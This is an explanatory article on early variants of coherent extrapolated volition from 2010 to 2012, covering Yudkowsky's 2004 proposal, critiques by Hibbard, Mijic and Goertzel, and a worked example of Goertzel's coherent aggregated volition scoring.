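# Early variants of coherent extrapolated volition, 2010 to 2012

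## What did coherent extrapolated volition propose, and what had it left open by 2010?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for the goal that builders should give a very powerful artificial intelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that such an AI should act on the wishes people would share if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to who they want to be. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He was working there on what he called Friendly AI, meaning advanced AI that reliably acts for human benefit. Between 2010 and 2012, several other people proposed variants of his idea or tried to restate it more exactly.

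Yudkowsky divided the work on Friendly AI into three problems: building an AI that keeps its goal intact while it rewrites its own code, choosing a good goal, and finding a way to specify goals that doesn't go fatally wrong. In his example of the last, programmers train an AI to make people smile, and it fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces. CEV deals only with choosing a good goal. This is the problem of goal content, which concerns what an AI pursues rather than the machinery that makes it pursue and keep its goals. Yudkowsky did not think it was the hardest of the three, and he complained that it got most of the attention because it was the most fun to argue about.

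Yudkowsky expected the alternative, writing down moral principles for the AI to follow, to fail even if the programmers got all the engineering right. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and a list of ten principles would leave out most of them. An AI that followed the list would override whatever was left out, perhaps keeping people from harm by taking away their liberty. The programmers might also be wrong about morality, and a fixed list would provide no way to correct their mistakes.

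Yudkowsky therefore looked for a way to let humanity answer the question, and he defended this choice with a thought experiment. Suppose that al-Qaeda programmers were about to build the first superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. Telling them to adopt Western values would be useless, but one could advise them not to trust their present selves, to work out what they would think if they knew more, and to include the whole world in the exercise. Yudkowsky concluded that he should follow the same advice.

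### Decision and volition

The proposal rests on a distinction between what a person decides and what they want in a fuller sense. Yudkowsky introduced it with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's usage, is for box B, because he would choose that box if he knew where the diamond was. A friend who knows this and gives Fred box A isn't helping him, even though Fred asked for it.

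Extrapolation is the step from what a person wants now to what the person would want under improved conditions. In the example of the boxes, this step is so small that it goes unnoticed, because changing one belief is enough to change Fred's choice. Yudkowsky then made Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asked what Fred would want the code of a Friendly AI to look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education and would have to settle moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask. Different possible Freds would end up writing different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them as himself. Some of his present wishes would still carry over directly. For example, he would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he does not know what a paperclip is.

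Yudkowsky used three quantities to describe how far an extrapolation of this kind deserves trust.

- *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now, and how firm the steps towards it were. At a short distance Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance he would need long education and argument, after which the answer would look obvious. At a long distance he would find the wish incomprehensible.
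- *Spread* measures unpredictability. If the best available forecast is a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow, his volition about the banana is spread out.
- *Muddle* measures self-contradiction. If Fred would refuse the banana on getting it and complain bitterly on not getting it, his volition is muddled.

Yudkowsky wrote that a helpful human should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at predicting such wishes and too fond of interfering in others' lives for their own good. He thought a superintelligent AI called for different precautions.

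### The clauses of the definition

The definition of CEV is one long sentence, which Yudkowsky described as poetic. Its first clauses set out the improved conditions. "Knew more" covers the diamond example, where the person's false belief is corrected to find what they would then want. "Thought faster" covers cases where the person has the facts but hasn't worked through them. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week of thought, see and prefer a much simpler way. Yudkowsky stretched this clause to include thinking *better* as well as faster, but warned that a cleverer self is also a more distant one. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later and plainer restatement in an online encyclopedia, people would know everything the AI knew and think as fast as it could.

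"Were more the people we wished we were" takes into account people's wishes about their own wishes. Most people have impulses they would remove if they could. On this account, a man who wants to kill out of hatred, but hopes to outgrow hatred, would not truly want the killing. The next clause, "had grown up farther together", means that the extrapolation has to include how people interact, rather than predict what each person would become in isolation. Yudkowsky included interaction because people change one another's minds, and he hoped that some social forces make them kinder.

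Two further clauses restrict where the AI may act on the result. First, the extrapolation must *converge*. Where humanity's future depends on decisions that nobody has made yet, the AI should keep the options open and wait. Second, people's wishes must *cohere*, which means that many extrapolated people strongly agree, without much muddle or spread, and few strongly disagree. A small group with strong, settled wishes can outweigh a larger one with vague preferences. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone, once extrapolated, might object to becoming paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI would have grounds to act only on the objection to paperclips.

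Yudkowsky expected some coherence because he thought many disagreements come from factual mistakes, poor reasoning, or impulses that people would rather not have, all of which the first clauses are meant to remove. He added that hatreds tend to cancel out because each side's hatred is aimed at the other, whereas the goodwill of a Gandhi extends to everyone and so adds up. He offered no data for this conjecture about human psychology, and he allowed that a kind minority might lose out to a selfish majority even after extrapolation.

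The last two clauses apply the definition to itself. The extrapolation should include only the desires that people would want it to include, and the process should be free to revise or replace itself if people would want that. For this reason Yudkowsky called CEV an *initial dynamic*, the process the AI runs first to work out humanity's extrapolated wishes. Depending on those wishes, the process might then be replaced by a constitution, a different AI, or no AI. CEV was a method for finding the solution, and Yudkowsky tried not to treat it as a picture of the future.

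### Why "no" should count for more than "yes"

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent a particular outcome than to bring one about, and he wanted distance, spread and muddle to weaken a positive instruction much faster than a warning. In his example, the extrapolation gives an 80% chance that our remote future selves will prize cheesecake enormously, for reasons that nobody alive can follow. That is a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now. Even if we cannot understand our far-off selves, they may be right that we are about to do something we will regret, and heeding such a warning about one narrow possibility leaves most other futures open. Steering everybody into one narrow future closes nearly all the others, so Yudkowsky demanded far more predictability and agreement before an AI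 did that.

People's extrapolated wishes might also be so unpredictable and contradictory that it makes no sense to speak of what humanity wants. In that case the AI must not guess. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or go through a controlled shutdown, so that the attempt fails "visibly and safely". Yudkowsky allowed the designers to try different extrapolation distances and two different orders for the steps before giving up, provided that they were looking only for coherence and not for an answer they liked.

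He considered one more safeguard, a person he called the Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Programmers could refuse to go ahead, but they could not adjust the result to their taste. He was not sure whether the finished theory would need such a judge.

### What the 2004 essay left blank

Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky warned that it stated what he currently wanted, not how to do it, and that it left out the technical side of Friendly AI altogether. He called spread, muddle and distance "ad hoc" and expected to replace them with something more principled. He also wrote that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005.

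The largest gap is the extrapolation procedure. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI does "something complicated" to get from a model of Fred's brain to Fred's volition, and he remarked that calling a process volition-extrapolating doesn't make it so. One could give the same name to a program that imagines Fred as a potted plant and reads meaning into the waving leaves. The result he hoped to approximate was roughly what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into a mind, had the person sit and think for a year, and watched the person's opinions over fifty years of growing up. This left open how much knowledge to add, which fifty years to use, and the order of the steps. Different choices could produce different people with different wishes, and Yudkowsky said that he was still working on the order of evaluation. He also didn't know whether the AI could predict people well enough without its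 simulations becoming conscious beings. Seven years later, in a discussion of *A review of proposals toward safe AI*, a survey from April 2011, one participant wrote that the procedure is "never really specified", and that some ways of filling it in would remove people's murderous wishes towards outsiders and others would not.

Yudkowsky also left aggregation, the step from many people's wishes to one set of goals, largely open. He said which things should raise coherence and which should lower it, but he gave no weights and no formula. Two days after first drafting the essay, he decided that rules requiring broad compromise might make it too hard for humanity to replace a poor first version of the process with a better one. He kept the old passage but added that its rules might not belong in the initial dynamic. A commenter on *Beginning resources for CEV research*, a reading list from 2011,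 wrote that without a method of aggregation, the outcome is "basically undefined".

By Yudkowsky's own standard, the 2004 essay described what an initial dynamic should achieve but did not supply one. He believed that the programmers' work could be somewhat imperfect, and if CEV is only a first step that can improve itself, perhaps nobody needs to get the missing details right in advance. But he also wrote that nobody can start from a vacuum, and that the initial dynamic has to be well defined in an engineering sense and good enough to answer extremely complex questions.

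### What critics had asked for

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Bill Hibbard saw problems beyond these gaps, though he granted that the theory improved on the Singularity Institute's earlier guidelines. Hibbard, who had his own plan for safe AI that would learn to promote long-term human happiness, mainly doubted that volitions would converge. He argued that any prediction of humanity's future is a probability distribution over many futures, and that there may be no single volition that holds across all of them. Yudkowsky had provided for this case with the safe shutdown. Hibbard replied that if the one cautious project shuts itself down, other groups can still build a superintelligence by other means, and that Yudkowsky had told his readers to stay out of political arguments about AI. This is a good objection, though it applies to any plan that a single careful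 group might follow.

Hibbard also found Yudkowsky inconsistent about how an AI recognises what people want. Yudkowsky mocked proposals that relied on human smiles, arguing that an AI would mistake drawings of smiles for real ones, yet he assumed that his own system would notice if humanity screamed. This is another form of the missing extrapolation procedure, because an AI has to find a person's wishes before it can improve on them. Hibbard's complaint that the theory assumed a "final" state of human history is weaker. Yudkowsky did speak of a last decision after which the programmers step back, but he designed CEV so that people could replace it, and said he didn't expect humanity to use it forever.

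The most complete inventory of what CEV still needed came from Roko Mijic, a regular participant in online discussions of Friendly AI. In February 2010 he argued that the strongest objection to CEV was the number of deep scientific and philosophical problems that somebody would have to solve first. His list ran as follows:

- predicting the result of a person's conscious deliberation without creating a conscious being in the process;
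- building a goal system that can draw new concepts out of a scanned human brain and restate its own goals in those terms;
- the "ontology problem" in ethics;
- an AI that can improve itself repeatedly without its goals drifting;
- a method for aggregating preferences;
- a formal version of reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's name for the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their particular judgements until the two fit;
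- an AI that can solve philosophical problems its designers cannot even conceive of;
- a choice of which people to include;
- getting all of this to work the first time, with no chance to test the whole system.

He added that if the major powers became involved, someone would also have to get them to agree on whose wishes counted most, without starting a war.

The ontology problem arises because people state their values in terms of some picture of the world, and science sometimes shows that the picture is wrong. For example, someone may care most about the fate of souls. If there are no souls, an AI that corrects the mistaken belief still has to decide what that concern should now apply to, and asking what the person would want if they "knew more" does not settle this. The diamond example does not show this difficulty, because the boxes and the diamond still exist after Fred learns the truth.

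Mijic's list mixes different kinds of gaps. Yudkowsky had already raised the question of conscious simulations in 2004, and had named goal stability as a separate part of the Friendly AI problem. He had also answered the question of whom to include by proposing everyone, which Mijic thought too risky. Others in the discussion replied that every plan for superintelligence faces the difficulty of getting everything right the first time, and that designers could test components and build in warning signs. One participant thought most of the list mainly required steady hard work to understand how human brains make decisions. The remaining problems are extrapolation, aggregation and the ontology problem, which are specific to CEV.

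### Five properties, and CEV as one way of having them

Mijic did more than object. On 8 March 2010 he spoke on "Bootstrapping safe AGI goal systems" at AGI-10 (2010), a conference in Lugano on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI with broad, human-like abilities. Four days later the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010), in *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, discussed ideas that Mijic had recently put forward, very likely those of the talk. By Goertzel's account, Mijic had named five properties that would be desirable in a superintelligence:

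- *Meta-algorithm*: the AI collects most of its goals from human minds while it is running, so that programmers do not have to write them in beforehand.
- *Factually correct beliefs*: the AI uses its superior knowledge to revise any preference that rests on a false belief.
- *Singleton*: people build only one superintelligence, and it takes control of everything within its physical reach.
- *Reflection*: individuals' or groups' preferences go through a process of examination and revision, in the manner of Rawls.
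- *Preference aggregation*: the AI somehow combines the preferences of a whole group.

CEV has all five features. It takes its goals from people, "knew more" corrects their beliefs, the clauses about who people wish they were supply the reflection, and coherence is a kind of aggregation. Yudkowsky also had in mind one AI acting for all of humanity. His sentence presents these features together, but Mijic listed them separately, so a designer could accept some, reject others, or meet the same requirement by a different method. For example, two systems might both aggregate preferences, but one might start from people's present wishes and the other from their extrapolated ones.

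Goertzel used the list in this way. He accepted the meta-algorithm, reflection and aggregation as good requirements. He thought it too early to say whether there should be only one superintelligence, and he wanted the AI to favour factual correctness without letting it override people's own attitudes in every case. Mijic's properties did not supply the details missing from the 2004 essay, and the "somehow" in the last property shows that the method of aggregation was still unspecified. Goertzel remarked at the time that nobody had formalised CEV even as far as he had formalised his own rough alternative, which he admitted was not very far.

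The main proposals of the next two years came in this order:

- **March 2010:** Mijic presents CEV as one of several ways to meet his five properties.
- **March 2010:** Goertzel proposes coherent aggregated volition (CAV), which seeks a consistent, compact and well-evidenced set of goals and beliefs close to those people now hold.
- **2010:** Nick Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, restates Yudkowsky's idea for the Singularity Institute as a "meta-level approach", in which an AI has a procedure for finding out which goals it should have.
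- **2011:** The reading list for CEV research gathers work on human motivation, extrapolation and decision theory, as groundwork for a more exact version.
- **2012:** Goertzel and Joel Pitt restate CAV as coherent blended volition (CBV), in which people work out a shared set of values together and must each accept the result.

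## Why did Ben Goertzel want to use people's actual wishes?

Goertzel had worked with the Singularity Institute. He helped design OpenCog, an open-source project to build a general AI, and his company Novamente and the Institute jointly funded its start in 2008. In an October 2010 essay, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) republished, he recalled taking the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute around that time, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. When the Singularity Institute decided that OpenCog no longer fitted its focus, he gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser.

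By then Goertzel disagreed with the Institute's leaders about how dangerous advanced AI was. As he understood them, they thought that anyone who built it without something close to a proof of safety would very probably end the human race. One of their reasons was that human values are fragile, so an AI that started with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for them. Goertzel thought human values were fairly robust, since they had already taken many forms and would go on changing. If he was right, a rough summary of what people want today might be good enough, though it would look reckless to anyone who thought a near miss would be fatal.

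### An earlier idea: let people check the extrapolation

Goertzel had doubts about extrapolation by August 2005, the year after Yudkowsky's essay. In a mailing list post, *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, Goertzel (2005) asked readers to suppose that minds far more intelligent than ours might tend to settle into a small number of end states, which he called attractors, and that the end state a person reached might depend heavily on the surroundings in which that person grew wiser. One person could then lead to several very different superhuman minds. An AI could pick the end state that most people would reach, averaged over all plausible surroundings, but Goertzel was not at all comfortable with settling the future of the universe that way.

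He didn't think Yudkowsky's Last Judge would solve this, because the judge can only answer yes or no. A judge with more power might divide the universe among the end states, in proportion to how often people reach them. But the minds in those end states might not want a division, and the judge would be imposing it on them.

Goertzel's alternative was to repeat the extrapolation and let people see the results. Humanity would build a machine that extrapolates its wishes, then study the output together. A second machine would extrapolate humanity's wishes as they stood after that study, people would study the new output, and so on. If the first machine were perfectly accurate, all the later ones should produce the same result. Real machines would use approximations, so he expected the early results to differ. Once the results had substantially matched for a few rounds, he would be willing to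 trust them somewhat. He liked that the scheme gave living people an explicit part in deciding their own fate.

Agreement between rounds is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Reading the first forecast may make people want what it predicts, and the second machine would then confirm a forecast that was originally wrong. Yudkowsky had a similar worry in 2004. He guessed that an AI would harm people by arguing with them, or even by showing them its reasoning, because people ought to invent their own philosophies. Otherwise, they might one day consult their extrapolated selves and learn that those selves only knew how to answer questions by consulting their own extrapolated selves.

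Goertzel offered the idea mainly for amusement and denied that it solved the problem of Friendly AI. He also thought that an accurate extrapolator would be far harder to build than a superhuman AI.

By March 2010 he still had this last doubt and still wanted to involve living people, but he had dropped the extrapolator. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* he used "volition" in what he considered its ordinary sense, roughly what a person chooses. He had also become more hopeful about building a working version. He thought programmers could already try a simplified form of coherent aggregated volition (CAV) on simple artificial agents, and that a version for all of humanity might become realistic within a few decades, once people understood the brain well and could scan it from outside.

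### Fred's murder and Fred's marriage

Goertzel's case against extrapolation starts from an example in Yudkowsky's 2004 essay. Fred has decided to murder Steve, and he explains that Steve hurts other people and needs to be stopped. This is a rationalisation, and his real reason is that he hates Steve. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. As he matures, he will stop believing in celestial beings, but his wish to be free of hatred will get stronger. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky concluded that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

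Goertzel copied this passage but changed the murder to a marriage. Fred wants to marry Susie because, he says, she is smart and sexy. He also believes that sex appeal is never a good reason to marry, and he hopes to become a being who feels no lust. Unconsciously, he is attracted to Susie because she reminds him of his mother. Without this attraction, he would be disgusted by the match, so by the same reasoning his volition does not include marrying her. Goertzel wrote that he would be "extremely wary" of any being that imposed such a conclusion on him while assuring him that it was what he really wanted. He supposed that most people would feel the same.

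The change of example is effective because nearly everyone wants to stop the murder for Steve's sake. Readers can accept that Fred doesn't truly want it without asking whether this is a good way to find out what Fred wants. The marriage has no victim to protect, so readers have to judge the method itself. Yudkowsky had seen part of this difficulty, and said that he would refuse to murder Steve whatever Fred wanted and was asking only whether the killing would count as *helping Fred*.

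Yudkowsky warned against extrapolating a friend's wishes too far, and added that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He meant this for humans dealing with humans, so it may not protect the marriage. In the murder case, he let an extrapolation that he classed as medium-distance override Fred's decision.

His rule that distance should weaken instructions more than warnings doesn't help Fred much either. "Don't marry her, you'll regret it" is a warning, so it would keep most of its force even from a rather remote Fred.

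A better reply is that CEV deals with humanity as a whole. The AI acts only where a great many extrapolated people strongly agree, and it is hard to see why they would strongly agree that Fred must not marry Susie. Yudkowsky also thought that CEV should choose a small set of background rules for the world and not manage the details of individual lives. However, he planned to leave this restraint out of the initial dynamic because he expected people's extrapolated wishes to supply it. Goertzel's example is therefore a strong objection to a machine that extrapolates one man and then rearranges his life, but a weaker objection to CEV, though Yudkowsky could only predict that the AI would leave marriages alone.

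Goertzel's ordinary sense of "volition" has a price too. He accepted that, on his definition, Fred's volition is to kill Steve and marry Susie.

### Which future Fred?

Goertzel's next objection was that even if we want to consult the Fred that Fred would like to be, there may be no single such person. Fred is inconsistent, and what he becomes will depend on what happens to him and on processes in his own mind that may be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow into large ones. There are many possible future Freds, and today's Fred might not regard all, or any, of them as himself.

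One could define the extrapolated Fred as an average of all these, but there is more than one way to average them. If sixty out of a hundred future Freds mildly regret marrying Susie and forty are overjoyed that they did, a simple count goes against the marriage, while an average weighted by strength of feeling favours it. Giving more weight to the Freds who most resemble the present one could produce yet another answer. Goertzel found it disturbing that such a choice might decide whether Fred "really" wants to marry.

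Yudkowsky would reply that the AI doesn't have to average the futures, because he described the output of the extrapolation as a range of possibilities. Futures that differ this much are a case of high spread, where the AI is supposed to leave the options open. If the hundred Freds split sixty to forty, the AI can't tell what Fred would want, and it should let him continue his courtship.

This answers the example as Goertzel wrote it, but part of the problem remains because someone still has to decide which futures to examine, how likely each one is, and how much disagreement among them is too much. These choices are also settings, and they determine when the AI acts.

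Yudkowsky also hoped that a population might be much easier to predict than a person. An AI unable to forecast Fred might still be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated humanity would agree on some proposition. That is plausible if the AI's uncertainties about each person are independent, because they then mostly cancel out. But Goertzel pointed out that each person's reaction to new beliefs depends on the reactions of those nearby, so a whole society could tip one way or the other, and adding more people would then do little to reduce the uncertainty. Yudkowsky himself thought that social interaction was probably intractable to predict, though he added that individual volition was no easier. How much this undermines CEV depends on how many important questions have the same answer in nearly all the futures, which neither man had any way to measure.

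Goertzel acknowledged that CAV also needs an average, but he wanted to average over people who exist, whose goals and beliefs one can at least try to find out.

### Repairing beliefs one at a time

Goertzel also drew on his own research with Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), a system for reasoning with uncertain beliefs. In some experiments, he started PLN with a set of beliefs that contradicted one another and tried to repair the set one belief at a time, replacing each with another that fitted the rest better. Sometimes the resulting set was very different from the original, even though a consistent set existed fairly close to the original.

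A series of changes to your beliefs can take you a long way from where you started, even if each change makes sense given the one before. Suppose you believe that a colleague is honest, that she told you she posted a letter, and that the post never loses anything, but the letter has not arrived. The smallest change is to accept that the post sometimes loses letters. If you begin instead by deciding that your colleague is a liar, you then have to revise everything else you believe on her word.

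Goertzel reported this in a single paragraph and gave no figures. He didn't state how often the drift occurred, how many beliefs were involved, or how he measured closeness beyond "commonsensical similarity measures". His report shows at most that step-by-step repair can miss a nearby solution, which is a familiar weakness of methods that evaluate only the next step. It doesn't estimate how likely this would be with human values, and Goertzel granted that the procedure was not exactly the same as CEV.

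Yudkowsky did, however, describe asking what a person would mean by "wisdom" if they knew more, then what that wiser self would mean by it, and so on. An early choice could change the direction of later ones, much as in the example of the letter. This makes it more worrying that he had not settled the order of the steps.

A larger difference between the two cases is that CEV doesn't have to end up near its starting point. Someone who learns a great deal and thinks hard may rightly end up far from their old opinions, as the hunter-gatherer Fred would after years of education. That is a failure only if staying close was part of the aim. It was part of Goertzel's aim, since one of CAV's criteria is average similarity to people's present goals and beliefs, but it was never part of Yudkowsky's.

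Yudkowsky proposed keeping track of the distance and trusting the result less as the distance grew. That would make a runaway extrapolation less dangerous, but it wouldn't help the AI find the closer solution. The AI would probably do nothing in cases where a modest and acceptable improvement was available. Yudkowsky was also no longer sure that this protection belonged in the initial dynamic.

### Growing up without a machine's help

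Goertzel's last objection, which he called an "uneasy feeling", would apply even to a perfect extrapolator. He thought that growing past one's own illusions and inconsistencies is part of being human. If Fred doesn't love Susie in the right way, finding this out for himself is part of being Fred. An AI that works it out in advance and arranges his world accordingly takes that away from him. Goertzel also suspected that a mind with all its irrationalities resolved might no longer feel recognisably human. CAV, by contrast, would summarise humanity as it is and then change along with it. In 2005, Hibbard had similarly preferred a continuing interaction between people and a superintelligence to a "final" volition computed beforehand.

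Yudkowsky had already answered a version of this complaint in his essay. Samantha Atkins had asked why humanity should not improve itself instead of accepting an alien "gift" that fixes its problems. He replied that he saw CEV as a breathing space in which people could grow up. He guessed that they would want it to give civilisation "emergency first aid" and not to do humanity's work for it. As people became wiser, their immediate decisions would come to match their extrapolated wishes, and they could then vote on things directly. He also wrote that he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match a CEV's, because he needed to make his own decisions to grow up.

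The two men therefore agreed that people should do their own growing, but they differed over how to ensure it. Yudkowsky expected that extrapolated humanity would ask the machine to limit itself to first aid, a forecast that could be wrong. Goertzel wanted to remove the extrapolation itself, because it lets a machine act on wishes that people have not yet grown into.

Yudkowsky also had a reason for wanting the machine to look ahead. He recalled how recently black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus, and he expected that some practice that seems normal today will horrify later generations. If an AI waits for people to notice by themselves, the practice continues in the meantime. Fred's bad marriage harms mostly Fred, and perhaps Susie, but if Fred learns from killing Steve, Steve is the one harmed. The argument from growth is persuasive for mistakes that mainly harm the person making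 them, and much less so for cruelty to others.

### What happens to hatred?

Goertzel conceded that CAV would probably inherit more of humanity's "bad" aspects than CEV would. The sharpest criticism of his proposal concerns this point, and came up in the 2011 discussion of *A review of proposals toward safe AI* on LessWrong, a forum used by many of Yudkowsky's readers. One participant, who had just read Goertzel's post, objected that CAV takes in people's wishes for the death of outsiders "unmodified", and so destroys the world. The participant complained that Goertzel had used a desire to murder as his example and then failed to deal with it.

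The same participant agreed with Goertzel that CEV was underspecified, but objected to how he had filled the gap. CEV doesn't specify the extrapolation procedure, and on this reading Goertzel had supplied an identity function, which in mathematics is a function that returns whatever you put into it. This procedure leaves people's wishes unchanged, so it is one of those that certainly fail to remove the hatred.

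This is mostly fair as a description of what CAV does to each person's wishes. Goertzel did suggest counting only the goals that people display in a reflective frame of mind, which would exclude the goals of someone in a rage but not a calm, settled hatred. The claim that CAV would destroy the world goes too far, because the wishes still have to be combined. CAV also favours beliefs with good evidence behind them, so a hatred based on a slander might lose support. Where two groups hate each other, averaging their wishes could weaken both hatreds, which is roughly what Yudkowsky expected to happen in CEV. But Goertzel's criteria don't reliably protect a small group that a large majority hates if there is no false belief to correct and nobody hates the majority back.

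In the comments under his post, Goertzel had argued that human goals and beliefs are all very similar compared with the other possible ones. This is reassuring if the alternative is a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, but it wouldn't reassure a persecuted minority, because their persecutors' goals and beliefs are also similar to everyone else's by this standard.

A second participant then asked what evidence there was that *extrapolation* would remove such hatred. This person understood the theory to be that people would outgrow the wish to kill outsiders if they had enough time to think, perhaps because they want it only as a means to something else, and thought this seemed unjustified too. The first participant admitted that the answer depended on the procedure, and that whoever built the system would have to fill in many details, as with everything in AI.

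Yudkowsky's best argument on this point answers the suggestion that other people are "rotten bastards". Anyone who makes that judgement is comparing people with a better kind of person, and a human brain imagined that better person. If people can imagine being kinder and would like to be, an extrapolation can build on that wish. He thought it unlikely that most people lack any such wish, but he called his own grounds for this "worthless reasoning" because they were only intuition. He also warned that if only a fifth of humanity cared about kindness, the rest might agree to a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent conscious beings and torture them. He called this sort of outcome "a real possibility" and would not adjust the initial dynamic to prevent it, so the remaining safeguard was the programmers' freedom to switch the AI off, or a Last Judge.

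The second participant didn't accept that this was a matter of detail. They argued that if an AI that draws its values from human minds can go just as wrong as one that follows a written moral theory, then neither approach is good enough and someone needs to find a third.

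## How would coherent aggregated volition choose an AI's goals?

CAV would choose an AI's goals by search. A program would generate possible sets of goals and beliefs, score each one, and keep the best it could find. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel described what the score should reward and left most of the details to whoever builds the program.

Goertzel called each candidate a "gobs", short for goal-and-belief set. He grouped an agent's goals with the beliefs that give them meaning because people usually state their goals in terms that depend on what they believe. For example, someone who wants to keep a village safe will ask for a fence if they believe wolves are nearby, or a new well if they believe the water is bad. A gobs can contradict itself, and one person can hold several of them to different degrees.

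The program also needs a rule for measuring how far apart two of these sets of goals and beliefs are, which Goertzel called a "gobs metric". People could disagree about the metric too. For example, two neighbours who both want to end poverty but hold opposite economic theories are close when compared by their goals but far apart when compared by their beliefs. Goertzel thought people would probably disagree less about the metric than about the goals and beliefs themselves.

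The program then looks for a single set that does well on four criteria:

- *Logical consistency*: its goals and beliefs don't contradict one another.
- *Compactness*: it has a short description.
- *Average similarity*: it is close, on average, to the sets that people in the population hold.
- *Evidence*: the available evidence supports its beliefs.

Goertzel gave no formula. The weighted sum below is a reconstruction, and a weighted sum is only one of the ways he mentioned of combining the criteria:

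$$\text{Score}(g) = w_1\,C(g) + w_2\,K(g) + w_3\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(g, g_i) + w_4\,E(g)$$

Here $g$ is the candidate set and $g_1$ to $g_n$ are the sets that the $n$ people hold. $C$ measures consistency, $K$ compactness and $E$ evidence, while $s(g, g_i)$ is the similarity between the candidate and person $i$'s set. The weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ determine how much each criterion counts. Only one of the four terms contains an average, although Goertzel later found that people took the whole of CAV to be an average of everyone's views.

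### The choices Goertzel left open

Before anyone could run this search, they would have to settle several things that Goertzel listed as free parameters:

- **The type of average.** He suggested a power average, which raises each similarity to some power *p*, averages the results, and takes the *p*-th root. The ordinary average has *p* = 1. High values of *p* give most influence to the people whom a set suits best, and strongly negative values to those it suits worst.
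- **How to combine the criteria.** One option is to choose weights, as in the formula. Another is to look for a Pareto optimum, which is a set that no other set beats on one criterion without doing worse on another. There are usually many of these, so someone still has to pick one.
- **The logic for judging consistency.** In ordinary logic, anything at all follows from a contradiction, so one small clash ruins the whole set. Other systems, called paraconsistent logics, contain the damage. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), a description of a later version of Goertzel's AI project, mentions them as a way for an AI to reason about goals that conflict.
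- **The measure of compactness.** How short a description is depends on the language it is written in.
- **The measure of evidence.**
- **The search method.** With three yes/no entries, there are only eight possible sets to check. With thirty there are more than a billion, so the program can't try them all and may settle on a set that merely beats its neighbours. Goertzel had criticised step-by-step repair of beliefs for missing good solutions nearby, and a poor choice of search method would expose CAV to the same problem.

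He added that the program could also choose the distance measure by a similar search, looking for one that is compact and close to the measures people already use. That search would require a further measure of how far apart two distance measures are. He thought going beyond that would be overkill.

Goertzel called the number of parameters "a feature not a bug". He meant CAV to be a general approach that different groups would use to produce a family of goal sets, all friendly to humans. The groups would argue about which set was best. He also strongly suspected that CEV would have just as many parameters if anyone wrote it down as precisely.

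### Ten people and three entries

An invented example makes it easier to see how much the parameters matter. Suppose ten people each say yes or no to three entries:

- **H**, a goal: drive out the outsiders.
- **B**, a belief: the outsiders are dangerous. This is false.
- **P**, a goal: protect everyone equally.

H and P conflict, so no consistent set can contain both. The similarity between two sets is the share of the three entries on which they match, and an entry that both leave out counts as a match. All the sets count as equally compact.

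In Case 1, six people hold H, B and P, and the other four hold only P. In Case 2, the six hold H and B but not P, and the four again hold only P. These are the average similarities for all eight possible sets:

| Candidate set | Consistent? | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, B and P | no | 0.733 | 0.533 |
| H and P | no | 0.667 | 0.467 |
| B and P | yes | 0.667 | 0.467 |
| P only | yes | 0.600 | 0.400 |
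| H and B | yes | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| H only | yes | 0.333 | 0.533 |
| B only | yes | 0.333 | 0.533 |
| none of them | yes | 0.267 | 0.467 |

In Case 1, the majority's own set has the highest similarity. It matches the six people completely and the other four on one entry out of three, which gives (6 × 1 + 4 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.733. But it contains both H and P, so a program that requires consistency will reject it. The best consistent set is "B and P" at 0.667, followed by "P only" at 0.6. Because B is false, the evidence criterion penalizes any set that includes it. If this penalty is larger than 0.067, the program selects "P only".

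If consistency is only one weighted criterion, the penalty for contradiction also has to be larger than 0.067. Otherwise the method will choose a set of goals that includes both protecting everyone and driving some of them out.

CAV does well here. Although six of the ten people want to drive out the outsiders, the AI ends up protecting everyone, because all ten hold the principle P and dropping it would reduce similarity five times as much as dropping H.

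In Case 2 the six don't accept that principle, so their own set, "H and B", is consistent and leads with 0.6. With the same penalty on B, the program chooses "H only", at 0.533, which removes the false belief but keeps the hostile goal.

Changing the weights would not help. The evidence criterion does not apply to H, because H is a goal, and H is consistent on its own. Only the similarity criterion distinguishes "H only" from the harmless sets without B, and it favours H because six people want it and four don't. A search for Pareto optima would return only two sets, "H and B" and "H only".

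Extrapolation might have done better. If the six want the outsiders gone because they think them dangerous, they might drop the goal on learning that they are not. CEV is supposed to predict whether they would. CAV does not try to predict this, because Goertzel thought such reactions too hard to predict. Even with extrapolation, the six might turn out to hate the outsiders anyway.

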